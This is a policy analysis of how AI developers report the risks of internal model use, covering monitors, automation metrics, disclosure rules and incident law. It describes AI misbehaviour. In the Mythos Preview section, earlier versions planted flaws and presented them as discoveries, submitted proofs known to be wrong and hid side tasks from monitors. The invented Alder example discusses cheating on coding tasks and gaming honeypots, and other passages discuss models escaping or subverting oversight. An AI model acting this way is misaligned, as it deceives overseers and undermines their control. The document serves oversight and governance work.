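The main objection is that the baseline includes other companies' products. A developer could justify weak safeguards by pointing to a rival that has released a similar model with weaker ones. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards in response to a rival only if it acknowledged the change publicly, judged that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase and remained more protective than the rival. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

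To make such an argument honestly, a developer would have to show that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. Rivals keep some of their safeguards secret, and a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to underestimate those safeguards. If every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Charnock and colleagues see a similar danger in disclosures about governance, which a company could use to show that a competitor's internal rules are even weaker. Delaney and colleagues' test shouldn't permit that comparison, because it refers to publicly available systems, not other companies' internal practices.

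Even an accurate comparison between developers can mislead, because the risk of losing control of a model adds up across them. Suppose ten developers each have a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping. Each can truthfully claim that its model is no more dangerous than the others, but the chance that at least one model escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

Small increases also accumulate over time. If each generation of models raised the risk by 10%, and developers considered each increase too small to matter, the risk would be about 2.6 times as high after ten generations. The *International AI Safety Report* therefore argues that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are comparing a model with the technology of, say, 2023 or with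 the riskiest models already available. Delaney and colleagues compare with the riskiest available models, so their baseline rises whenever a company releases a more dangerous one.

The comparison is still worth including as evidence, especially about insiders, if the developer names the systems it compared and the date. But it shouldn't be the only standard. A developer should also show how the risk has changed since a fixed date, and set a limit on total risk that stays the same when its rivals become less careful.

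### A worked example

The following report is invented. A company called Alder has developed a coding model, Alder 5, which 400 of its staff use to write and test training code. Alder hasn't released the model, and its best public model is Alder 4. A summary of its evidence might look like this:

| | The model | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Alder 5 completes 70% of a sample of the company's engineering tasks, against 45% for Alder 4. It failed all 20 tests of whether it could hide a forbidden side task. | A helpful-only version scores 61% on a virology test. The best public model scores 58%. |
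| Motive | Alder 5 didn't misbehave in 2,000 honeypot tests. Staff recorded 14 cases in which it cheated on coding tasks. | Everyone with access to the helpful-only version passed a background check. Staff broke security rules three times, apparently without malice. |
| Opportunity | Alder 5 can edit training code, and experts review 40% of its changes. A monitor catches 90% of known bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. | 400 people can query the model, 25 can use the helpful-only version and six can copy the weights, which requires a second person's approval. |

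Alder can't rely for long on the argument that its models lack the means to cause harm. Alder 5 is already a much better engineer than Alder 4, so the argument depends on Alder 5's failure to hide side tasks, and the next model might be able to hide them.

The honeypot result is encouraging, but the report should state how uncertain it is. If Alder 5 misbehaved at random in 0.15% of such situations, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 2,000 tests. Alder should therefore report a rate below roughly 0.15%, not zero. If the model meets 10,000 comparable situations a day in real work, a rate of 0.15% would mean 15 bad actions a day. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. The strongest reason to doubt that assumption is that a model that cheats on coding tasks may also have recognised the honeypots and behaved well for that reason.

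The virology scores suggest that the helpful-only version adds little to what an insider could get elsewhere. But the public model may refuse harmful requests that the helpful-only version would answer, so the small difference in scores could understate the added risk. Alder ran no controlled experiment with people this time. It should explain why, perhaps by noting that the score has barely changed since its last experiment, and acknowledge that it has no comparable evidence about chemical weapons.

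Alder's report should give the monitor's false-alarm rate as well as the share of known bad actions it catches, which is 90%. Suppose Alder 5 takes one million harmless actions and ten bad ones a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor would flag 10,000 harmless actions and nine bad ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, Alder would need more than 100 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

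If Alder's staff can check only 500 alarms a day and choose them at random, they will find a bad action about once every two days, or less than 5% of all bad actions. A monitor that catches only 70% of bad actions but wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones would produce about 107 alarms a day, and the same staff could check them all and find seven bad actions. Alder could also improve on random selection by checking the most suspicious alarms first. To judge how well the monitoring works, readers need to know the share of bad actions the monitor catches, the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags, the number of actions, and the number of alarms that people review. The 90% catch rate applies to known bad actions, and the monitor may do worse against a kind of misbehaviour that Alder hasn't thought of.

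## How can developers report on AI that does AI research?

Alder's report could convince readers that Alder 5 is well guarded without revealing that the model is helping to finish Alder 6 in half the usual time. Safety tests, outside reviews and new rules take time. If research speeds up and they don't, each new model gets less scrutiny before staff start using it, even if no model misbehaves and no employee breaks a rule. Charnock and colleagues ask how much computing power goes to privileged tasks, but a developer could answer without saying whether its research was getting faster.

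Experts disagree about how far AI will speed up AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. According to CSET, some observers expect full automation, possibly followed by a rapid acceleration that would make AI harder for people to understand and control. Others regard the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

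Outsiders have little evidence for deciding between these views. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks measure what models can do, but only direct evidence from inside AI companies can show how much the models speed up AI development.

### Fourteen possible metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that could supply this evidence. Some track how much of the research AI does, some the pace of AI progress, and others oversight, which the paper defines as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Its main concern is the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets.

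Automation could narrow this gap, because it gives researchers more time for checking and because AI systems leave detailed logs of their work. But it could also widen the gap, because agents produce more code and experiments for people to review, and researchers who no longer write code themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

| Metric | What the developer would record | What it could miss |
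|---|---|---|
| 1. AI research tests | Models' scores on tasks such as replicating papers or choosing ideas to test | Long, messy projects with unclear goals |
| 2. Comparisons with people | Results for AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Differences that come from the choice of people or tasks |
| 3. Oversight red-teaming | The share of planted sabotage attempts that the developer's oversight catches | Whether models would attempt sabotage unprompted |
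| 4. Misalignment tests | How readily models deceive, sabotage or cheat in research settings | Misbehaviour by models that recognise the test |
| 5. Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | The cause of the fall, and any change in the best achievable score |
| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' estimates of how much time AI saves them | Tasks that researchers no longer consider part of their job |
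| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Whether the decisions were good |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on research, on directing AI and on checking its output | Mental effort, and thinking away from the screen |
| 9. Review retrospectives | Defects in AI output, when they came to light and who had reviewed the work | Defects that nobody finds |
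| 10. Subversion incidents | The number, severity and causes of real attempts to undermine research | Attempts that nobody detects |
| 11. Headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers on each team | Other reasons for hiring or layoffs |
| 12. Compute use | How computing power divides between training, experiments, internal AI work and customers | Changes in efficiency or customer demand |
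| 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of R&D spending | Changes in prices, and wasteful spending |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do with each level of human approval | Exceptions to the rules, and approval without real checking |

The easiest metrics to collect mostly concern the extent of automation. Developers already run benchmarks and track R&D spending for budgets and tax, and they can easily survey their staff. Testing oversight directly is harder. To run a red-teaming experiment, a form of control evaluation, a developer has to build a realistic copy of its research environment. To run a review retrospective, it has to record which parts of each output AI produced, who checked them and when any defects were found.

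Compute efficiency is one of the few metrics that measure progress directly. If a model needs half as much computing power as last year's to reach the same score, efficiency has doubled. But this doesn't show that AI caused the improvement, or even that anyone had a new idea. Some designs gain more from scale than others, so a company can become more efficient just by training larger models. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind current language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

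Capital share can be just as misleading. Suppose a company's research spending is $700 million on computing and $300 million on staff and other costs, a capital share of 70%. If the price of computing rises by 50% and nothing else changes, the share rises to about 78%, even though AI does no more of the work.

Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics in combination. For example, a count of subversion incidents means little without some idea of how many incidents the developer misses. If a company records ten real attempts and its oversight catches half of planted ones, the true number may be about 20. If its oversight catches 90%, the true number may be about 11. (Both estimates assume that real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones.)

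Averages can also hide differences between teams. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure. If AI doubled the output of the team that trains models but raised the safety team's output by only a fifth, a company-wide figure would overstate the safety team's gain. Chan and colleagues want companies to track the two kinds of research separately, starting with test scores and staff surveys.

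Developers would collect most of these figures themselves, and they have reasons to distort them. A company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention, or publicise only its strong benchmark results to attract customers and recruits. Outsiders can estimate a few metrics from public sources, such as headcount from LinkedIn. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for four of the more revealing metrics (AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute use and capital share), perhaps publishing only totals for the industry.

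They acknowledge that many of the metrics lag behind events, so there may be less time to intervene once the numbers look worrying. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) adds that it is unclear what value of any of these metrics would indicate excessive risk. A report could therefore show automation rising every quarter when no one has agreed how the company should respond.

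### Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. At AL5, a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

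Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled its internal records from July, including Slack messages, and extracted about 15,000 tasks. It sorted these into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

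Claude thus rates its own role in the company. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The rating model might overstate Claude's role by crediting it with a plan that an engineer had worked out in conversation, or understate it by overlooking help from Claude that nobody wrote down. Anthropic could check for these errors by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks.

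The direction of the steep rise is also more certain than its size. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a large share of them to AL4 at once. And a list of tasks from July may describe the company's work in February less well.

Anthropic published figures on oversight alongside the index. In August, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system looked for problems afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those transcripts went to people.

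Business Today puts the flagging rate at one or two transcripts per thousand. If that rate and the weekly total cover the same transcripts, the system sent only about one in every one to two million of them to people. This may be enough if the automated monitors are good, but the published figures don't include the share of bad actions the monitors catch.

In one week of July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI R&D computing power for safety work. For R&D that AI drove, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. Publishing such figures regularly would at least show whether the safety share was shrinking as automation grew.

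None of these figures measures whether staff understand what Claude produces. A person can supervise a task and approve the result without understanding it, so work that no human understands can still count as "leads", as Bodkin and colleagues point out. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

They propose to measure understanding through "comprehension audits". An independent auditor would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. The staff would need a thorough grasp of its design, its implementation and the process behind it, but wouldn't have to explain a model's behaviour better than the field as a whole can. If they failed, they would have to stop work on it until they understood it well enough. Chan and colleagues'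 metrics carry no such consequence. But the audit would cover only a sample of the work, and a developer would have to accept delays whenever its staff failed.

### Why companies' figures don't compare

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, a post from early September 2026, that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

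OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports don't show whose models are more independent, because they measure different things. OpenAI reports whether agents complete tasks of a given length and how often people intervene, while Anthropic reports the share of its work at each level of automation. Anthropic's definition of "leads" allows a person to correct the model's course, so an OpenAI task that needed an intervention might still count as AI-led at Anthropic. OpenAI's AI intern also doesn't show that the company is ahead, because a system that can do an intern's work might do 5% of a company's research or 50%, depending on how much staff use it.

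Comparing companies by the share of their code that AI writes can be misleading. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. But a company could report a higher percentage than another just because its agents use twice as many lines to write the same program.

Task counts have a similar problem. Suppose AI leads two of a company's ten projects, or 20%. If staff split each of those two projects into three tasks in their records and leave the other eight as they are, AI leads six of fourteen tasks, or 43%, though nobody has changed how they work.

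The companies' safety frameworks don't provide a common unit either. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement if its impact is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold is about the pace of progress and OpenAI's is about the help staff receive, so a company could cross OpenAI's threshold and remain well short of Anthropic's.

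Anthropic says other companies could publish measurements like its own, but acknowledges that no standard method exists. Even with a shared scale, companies would need common rules for what counts as a task, how much weight each task gets and who assigns the levels.

### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report by Ghaffary, called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But Claude might lead many experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before, or finish its code quickly and then wait for computing time.

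People can also become the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. The company described this as an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a process. If AI does a share *p* of the original work *k* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

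*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 80 of them spent on coding that AI can do ten times as fast. The coding then takes eight hours and the whole project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If people need another 20 hours to review the extra code, the project takes 48 hours and the speedup falls to about 2.1 times.

By the same formula, a small increase in the share of research work that AI does can matter a great deal once that share is high. If AI did 90% of the work in almost no time, research would go ten times as fast. At 99%, it would go a hundred times as fast. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck could accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. Their example, taken from Toner and colleagues, is setting the high-level direction of research. Headcount might not fall until that bottleneck is automated,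 because people become more valuable while progress still depends on them.

Anthropic can therefore report, without contradiction, a steep rise in AI-led work and no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, though METR found the case on automated R&D in the company's February report inadequate. Readers need both kinds of figure because they can't infer the speed of research from the share of AI-led work, or tell from the current pace how close the company is to removing the last bottleneck.

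### A proposal for mandatory disclosure

Anthropic and OpenAI publish these figures voluntarily and can stop or change their methods at any time. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants disclosure to be mandatory and uniform. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on an ARI framework that would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. ARI's August blueprint for federal legislation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), contains a detailed disclosure scheme of this kind.

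The blueprint covers developers that have started to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because this test uses spending rather than revenue, it would include a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing. California's SB 53 could miss such a laboratory. The blueprint also counts internal use as deployment.

ARI borrows its schedule from the reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each developer would report every quarter on the automation of its AI research. A developer that discovered a material change between reports would have four business days to file another, including any measures in its safety framework that the change had activated. The blueprint doesn't define a material change. Claude's share of AI-led work rose by an average of about four percentage points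 a month, and a company could argue that no single month's increase was material, although the quarterly report would still show the total increase.

The reports would have to contain figures that an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. Developers could add estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. Preferring checkable figures is sensible because computing clusters keep records, while estimates of saved time are subjective. But if a company's agents became twice as efficient, they could do the same research with half the computing power, and the reported share would fall.

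A federal regulator would receive the reports in confidence. ARI does not specify which agency, but mentions the Department of Commerce as a possibility. Developers would publish summaries of only the material on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. The government would also publish combined reports on the industry. If a report raised concerns, the regulator could examine the developer or send an accredited outside verifier with access to the developer's records. A developer would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

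Each report would also have to describe human review, including the share of autonomous output that people examine. ARI would test whether this oversight is meaningful. People must be able to intervene, and actually do so, before the AI's work enters the wider research process. They need enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe, and material control over its autonomous decisions. The output must also be small and slow enough for a supervisor to assess "each distinct automated R&D action".

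That last condition, if read literally, is already impossible to meet in practice. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. At ten seconds each, checking them all would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month of full-time work for more than 17,000 people. A regulator would have to decide whether an "action" means a single command or a whole experiment, and whether an action counts as assessed by a person if that person relied on AI monitors. If the regulator accepted AI monitors without testing them, a company could report full oversight even if its staff had read almost none of the agents' work.

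## When should a report be made?

ARI's blueprint combines quarterly reports with extra reports on material changes. A developer could also report before its staff start using a model, or wait until release. The timing matters because internal use may last only a few weeks.

### Four possible rules

| When the report is due | What it would reveal | What it would miss | How a developer could get round it |
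|---|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | Dangers that tests can find in advance | Behaviour that appears only in real work, and later changes | Describe early use as testing |
| On a fixed schedule | Small changes that have added up | Models that staff start using and the company releases between two reports | Start using a model just after a report |
| After a material change | Large jumps in capability or access | Gradual change | Split a large change into small ones |
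| At release | The fullest set of test results | All earlier internal use, and models never released | Postpone or cancel the release |

Only a report made before use begins lets readers object before the model can access the company's code. Under the other rules, readers learn about the risk after the developer has taken it.

A fixed schedule is probably the easiest rule to enforce, as Charnock and colleagues point out, because a regulator can see at once whether a report has arrived. But whether the report arrives in time depends partly on luck. Suppose reports are due every 91 days, and staff use a new model for 42 days before its release. If the starting date is random, there is a 42/91 or 46% chance that a report falls due during those 42 days. For a model that staff use for only three weeks, the chance is 23%.

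Deadlines can also lead to hasty work. Anthropic once promised to evaluate its models every three months, and in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late. It said the delay had made the tests better, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing them.

Reporting at release is convenient for developers, who can add a section on internal use to the system card. Charnock and colleagues object that a system card may leave out work that didn't contribute to the released model, such as ongoing research or the evaluation of other models. They prefer a separate periodic report, which also doesn't depend on developers continuing to publish system cards.

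### Models that keep changing

Kwon and Casper argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI laws take their timing from product regulation. Product regulation is based on the assumptions that a company finishes developing a product before deploying it, that the risks come from use outside the company, and that legal duties should begin when the product enters the market. These assumptions fit internal use of AI badly. Kwon and Casper find three resulting gaps in the EU's rules, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025.

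The Senate bill would make developers of advanced AI hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would ban those that didn't comply from deploying their models. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban wouldn't affect a developer that used its model only internally.

Regulators also can't ask about a powerful model unless they know it exists, and internal use attracts little outside attention. New York's registration requirement will help officials identify the companies, but not their internal models.

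The third gap matters most for timing. Customers want a product that behaves the same way from week to week, so developers release models in distinct versions. Stability is less necessary inside the company, where a developer can fine-tune a model every day on its own code, connect it to other models, or split it into variants for different teams. A test of the original model is then weak evidence about the versions staff are using.

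Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a developer assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily throughout February while adding tools and changing how staff use it. By March it may have very different capabilities. If the developer considered each change too small to matter, it may never have had to report any of them. The developer must eventually submit its quarterly summary, but Kwon and Casper worry that such summaries may be little more than "periodic snapshots of moving targets".

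If a company reports only updates that raise a model's score on an engineering test by at least five points, twenty updates worth one point each could take the score from 50% to 70% without a report. If the company compared each version with the last one it reported, rather than with the previous version, it would have to report after the fifth update.

A related problem with requiring a report before deployment is that staff may move gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it, so there is no particular day on which deployment begins.

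This critique shows how the rules could fail, but Kwon and Casper don't measure how often internal models change or how much the changes matter. The critique is also less convincing for a newly trained model than for a series of small updates, because a company can often name the day it gave staff access to a new model.

Kwon and Casper discuss several remedies without endorsing any. Governments could require a new assessment when a model shows a certain capability, takes on a certain kind of task or has a pattern of worrying incidents. But developers might respond by training models to pass the tests, and officials would have to keep the criteria up to date. Developers could instead keep continuous, auditable records of modifications, evaluations and incidents, which regulators would inspect periodically. Continuous records suit a changing system best, but they cost more and are useful only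 if someone with enough expertise reads them.

### Combining a trigger with a schedule

Delaney and colleagues propose a procedure that combines two of the rules. The developer asks three questions:

1. Is the system riskier than any the developer has released? It could be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or be trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If it isn't riskier, the developer owes nothing beyond its basic legal obligations.
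2. Has something invalidated the last safety case? The answer is yes if there is no safety case yet, if the risk from means, motive or opportunity has increased since the last report, or if there has been a serious and unforeseen incident. The developer then has 14 days to submit an update, which covers everything if the old argument has largely failed and only the affected parts if most of it still holds.
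3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer submits a quarterly report, which may largely repeat the previous one.

The invented coding model, Alder 5, is more capable than anything Alder has released and has no safety case, so Alder must submit a full report within 14 days. If Alder later lets the model launch training runs by itself, Alder must submit a shorter update on that change, because it gives the model more opportunity to cause harm. If nothing else changes for three months, a brief report with new figures on access and incidents is enough.

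The second question largely avoids the problem of small updates, because the developer compares the current risk with the risk at the last report. The quarterly report is a further precaution in case the developer overlooks a gradual change.

The first question works less well. Once a developer releases a model, that model no longer counts as riskier than anything the developer has released, even if staff then let it edit training code. Delaney and colleagues include expanded access in their definition of internal use, but not in the three examples that accompany this question. They also say that adding a single tool doesn't by itself bring a system the developer has already assessed into scope, which is sensible if the tool is a calculator but not if it can launch training runs.

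Charnock and colleagues would require a report whenever there is "a significant change" in how a developer uses its models, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. They suggest that a change might count as significant if it invalidates a safety case, and agree that a report should be longer when the risk has grown more. But they would also have developers report any new privileged use, even if the existing safety case covers it. This would fill the gap for released models that are given more sensitive work.

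Unlike Delaney and colleagues, they don't say how many days after a significant change the report is due. They acknowledge that such changes may be frequent, which could tempt companies to rush their reports or file them improperly.

### Who decides what is significant?

Under both proposals and most existing rules, the developer decides whether a change is significant. The EU's Code of Practice mentions access to additional tools and more computing power at the time of use as possible reasons to update a Model Report, but the duty to update depends on whether the provider has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier justification no longer holds. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when it has modified a model enough to require disclosure, and lets the developer choose the criteria.

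Anthropic has already changed its criteria. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the February 2026 version of the company's policy covered internal models only when Anthropic determined that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Under the version in force since July, Anthropic compares an internal model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including other internal ones. This saves the company from writing a new analysis of each similar model, but whenever it publishes an analysis of a riskier model, later models must pose more risk to require one.

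The July version also allows a Risk Report to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If staff start using a model the day after that cut-off and the next report comes six months after the last, almost seven months could pass before a regular report covers the model. Anthropic would have to publish something sooner only if it determined that the model posed much greater risks. The next Risk Report must review whether any decision to start using such a model between reports still looks reasonable. That review is useful, but Anthropic would again be judging its own decision.

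Regulators could reduce this discretion by setting thresholds that require less judgement. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring a company to comply once the total computing power it has used to run a model passes a set limit. Such a limit would be easier to verify than a judgement about risk, but a harmless model that staff use heavily might exceed it, while a dangerous model that they rarely use might not.

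Another option is a short list of events that always require a report, such as the first internal use of a newly pretrained model, the first staff access to a helpful-only version, or new permission to change training code. A company's own records should show when each event happened. Some of the reports would be unnecessary, but they could be brief, and a developer couldn't avoid them by calling the event minor.

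### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, when it also gave a small group of outside partners access and published a system card and a separate assessment of misalignment risk. The timing of a report would have depended heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Report due | Days after first internal use |
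|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | 24 February | 0 |
| Within 14 days of first use | 10 March | 14 |
| At the announcement | 7 April | 42 |
| Quarterly, if the last report was on 31 January (an assumed date) | 30 April | 65 |

On the assumed schedule, the quarterly report would have arrived 23 days after the announcement. If the three months had instead begun on 1 January, when SB 53 took effect, the report would have been due on 1 April, six days before the announcement. Either way, staff would have used the model for at least five weeks before the report arrived.

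Under a 14-day rule, a regulator would have received a report four weeks before the announcement, provided the 14 days were counted from first use. If they began only when the company concluded that its old safety case had failed, the company could delay the report by putting off that conclusion.

Anthropic's policy shows how much a deadline's starting point matters. The version that took effect on 24 February, the day staff got access, gave Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model was in scope. If Anthropic made that determination on the first day, the analysis was due on 26 March. Anthropic published it on 7 April, which met the deadline only if the determination came on 8 March or later. The policy didn't require Anthropic to disclose the date of the determination, so outsiders can't tell from the policy and the publication date whether it met the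 deadline.

A periodic report can quickly become outdated. The most capable model discussed in the February Risk Report was Claude Opus 4.6, but by the end of that month, Anthropic's staff had access to a much more capable one.

A shorter deadline would probably lead to more mistakes. Three days after publishing its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic revised it to clarify, among other things, that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. A developer with 14 days instead of six weeks would need to be able to correct its report in the same way.

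### What a 24-hour review could establish

Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview before giving it to staff widely. With earlier models, it had allowed internal use as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. This time, early signs of strong capabilities worried the company, so it kept the model out of internal coding agents for 24 hours while a small group tested it. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, calls this review an important detail that others had overlooked.

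Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities and how well it could evade safeguards. They also gave it a week's worth of requests that staff had made to coding agents, and tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed the findings before allowing wider use.

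The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes invented steps in its work or submitted proofs it knew were wrong. These findings gave Anthropic some grounds for starting internal use with monitoring, and they would have been useful to a regulator on the same day.

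The review didn't reveal the worst behaviour, which Anthropic found only by monitoring later use. The company recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. It acknowledged that it hadn't known how risky the model was when it first gave staff access, partly because its automated tests couldn't easily imitate very long sessions on networked computers. The small group of testers also couldn't reproduce the variety of real work, and the short deadline encouraged them to look for blatant failures.

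Rare behaviour is hard to find in a day of testing. Anthropic's monitoring later found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's responses. For example, earlier versions occasionally planted a flaw in the software they were testing and then presented it as a discovery. To have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that rare at least once, testers would need about 1.5 million responses, even if the model behaved the same way in tests as in normal use.

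More tests of the same kind might not have changed the conclusion. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's inclinations separately from its abilities, every version it had used seemed less risky than Opus 4.6. The added danger came from what a more capable model could do and from the new tasks staff gave it. So a report written before first use could have accurately described the model as better behaved than its predecessor and still underestimated the risk.

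A report at release can also mislead by leaving out earlier versions that posed the greatest risk to the developer's own systems. Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response to what it saw, and most of the test results in the system card describe the final version. But Anthropic chose to discuss the earlier, worse-behaved versions as well.

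## How are incidents during internal use disclosed?

Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong, unlike internal-use risk reports, which assess what could. Developers usually have to submit an incident report within hours or days of learning about the event. In California, members of the public can submit incident reports too, through the Cal OES portal.

In 2026 the public learned of at least four cases in which models that a developer was using or testing internally acted outside the company without permission. As far as the public record shows, none of these disclosures was made to meet a legal duty to report.

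### What counts as a reportable incident?

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three depend on actual harm, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains. The fourth concerns deception, and FindLaw reproduces its wording from a parallel definition in California's Labor Code:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
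- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A developer must report a loss of control if it injures even one person. But property damage counts only if it is catastrophic, meaning more than $1 billion. If a model escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of other companies' data without injuring anyone, its developer would have to report this only if the model had also used deception.

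California legislators chose this narrow scope. In 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office said an earlier version of the bill required reports of "major cyber-attacks" and loss of control. A later California Legislature analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The last item helps officials separate failures inside the company from failures among its customers. But "internal use"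 could refer to an employee's coding session, a training run or a safety test, and the statute doesn't require the form to specify which.

Developers can amend a report later, so they don't have to finish an investigation before filing.

New York's RAISE Act will use a similar definition when it takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same category of deception, the same exception for evaluations, and the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. In other cases, developers will have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's form will also cover internal use, as IRMI notes.

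New York's 72-hour reporting deadline may also start running sooner than California's 15-day one. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that New York companies would have to report an incident if they reasonably believed one had occurred, whereas California requires a report only once an incident has definitely occurred. The article described the version of the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, which legislators planned to rewrite substantially.

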